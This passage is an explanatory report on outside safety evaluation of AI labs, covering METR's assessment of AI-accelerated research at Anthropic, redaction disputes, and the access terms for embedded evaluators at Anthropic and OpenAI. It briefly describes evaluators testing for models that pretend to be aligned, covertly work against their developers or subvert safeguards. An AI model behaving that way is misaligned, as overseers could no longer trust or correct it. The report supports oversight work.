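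METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's employees had given much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. If half of the work needed to improve a model goes 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before, the whole process is only about 1.8 times as fast.

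METR used these findings to judge the chapter on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

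Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than it would like. METR's staff were unsure how to read some of the data, and their view of what might slow progress changed several times during the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

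He may be right, but a second team with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without anyone publishing it. Brundage and colleagues reserve several independent teams for their highest level of assurance, but this case suggests that such teams would also be useful at much lower levels, wherever the company can redact the evidence that matters most.

It isn't obvious whether a finding of rapid progress served Anthropic's interests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. The finding could attract investors, but it could also alarm regulators. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its safety policy.

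### Six evaluators with employee-level access

These reviews each had an end date and a fixed question. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September. Six METR employees now work as embedded evaluators, with desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague.

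Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of frontier models, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe:

1. They have the expertise to analyse what a model can do and to recognise when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned.
2. They are independent of the company, with no shares in it and no financial or operational dependence on it.
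3. They have enough access to see how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, as well as the model itself.
4. They are free to publish what they observe.

METR meets most of these, but it still needs the company's permission to get access, and it cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will try to share such details when they really matter.

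Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In June, by contrast, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

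The embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who deal with Anthropic on other projects can't see its material. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can point out the team's mistakes.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which gives it employee-level access.

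SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. As a reviewer in the first tier, it doesn't have the freedom to publish, which Anthropic names as its fourth condition. SecureBio's own rules bar developers from removing a result because it looks bad, but whether this holds will depend on how Anthropic uses its power of approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

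Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiners.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo Research published about the terms.

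| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally; a longer study planned for early 2027 |
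| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Apollo will check four claims about OpenAI: that training didn't reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo will see training data, unreleased models and records of flagged behaviour. If a well-equipped auditor tried to refute all four claims and couldn't refute any of them, outsiders would have much better reason to trust OpenAI's models than they have now.

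But each evaluator examines only one part of the company. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which the Illinois audits will cover. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment but ended up with a study of a single training run.

The rules on talking to staff are also much tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

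OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that redactions may leave outsiders unable to check how Apollo reached its findings. The same applies to readers of METR's November report, so the two companies differ less in how far outsiders can check the findings than in access to staff.

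### The dismissed researchers' criticism and OpenAI's answer

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, officially for breaking its rules on sensitive information, were among the sharpest critics of the November agreements. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

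One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer.

Anyone can check the main complaint by comparing the promise with the published terms, so it doesn't depend on the word of people who may hold a grudge against the company that just dismissed them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made this comparison and reached a similar view. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews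 matter because employees point out what evaluators have overlooked.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

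Standards are lacking, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI chose narrower terms than Anthropic had announced a month earlier. The value of being able to request more interviews depends on how often OpenAI agrees. Apollo could state in its reports how many such requests it made and how many OpenAI granted, so that readers can judge this.
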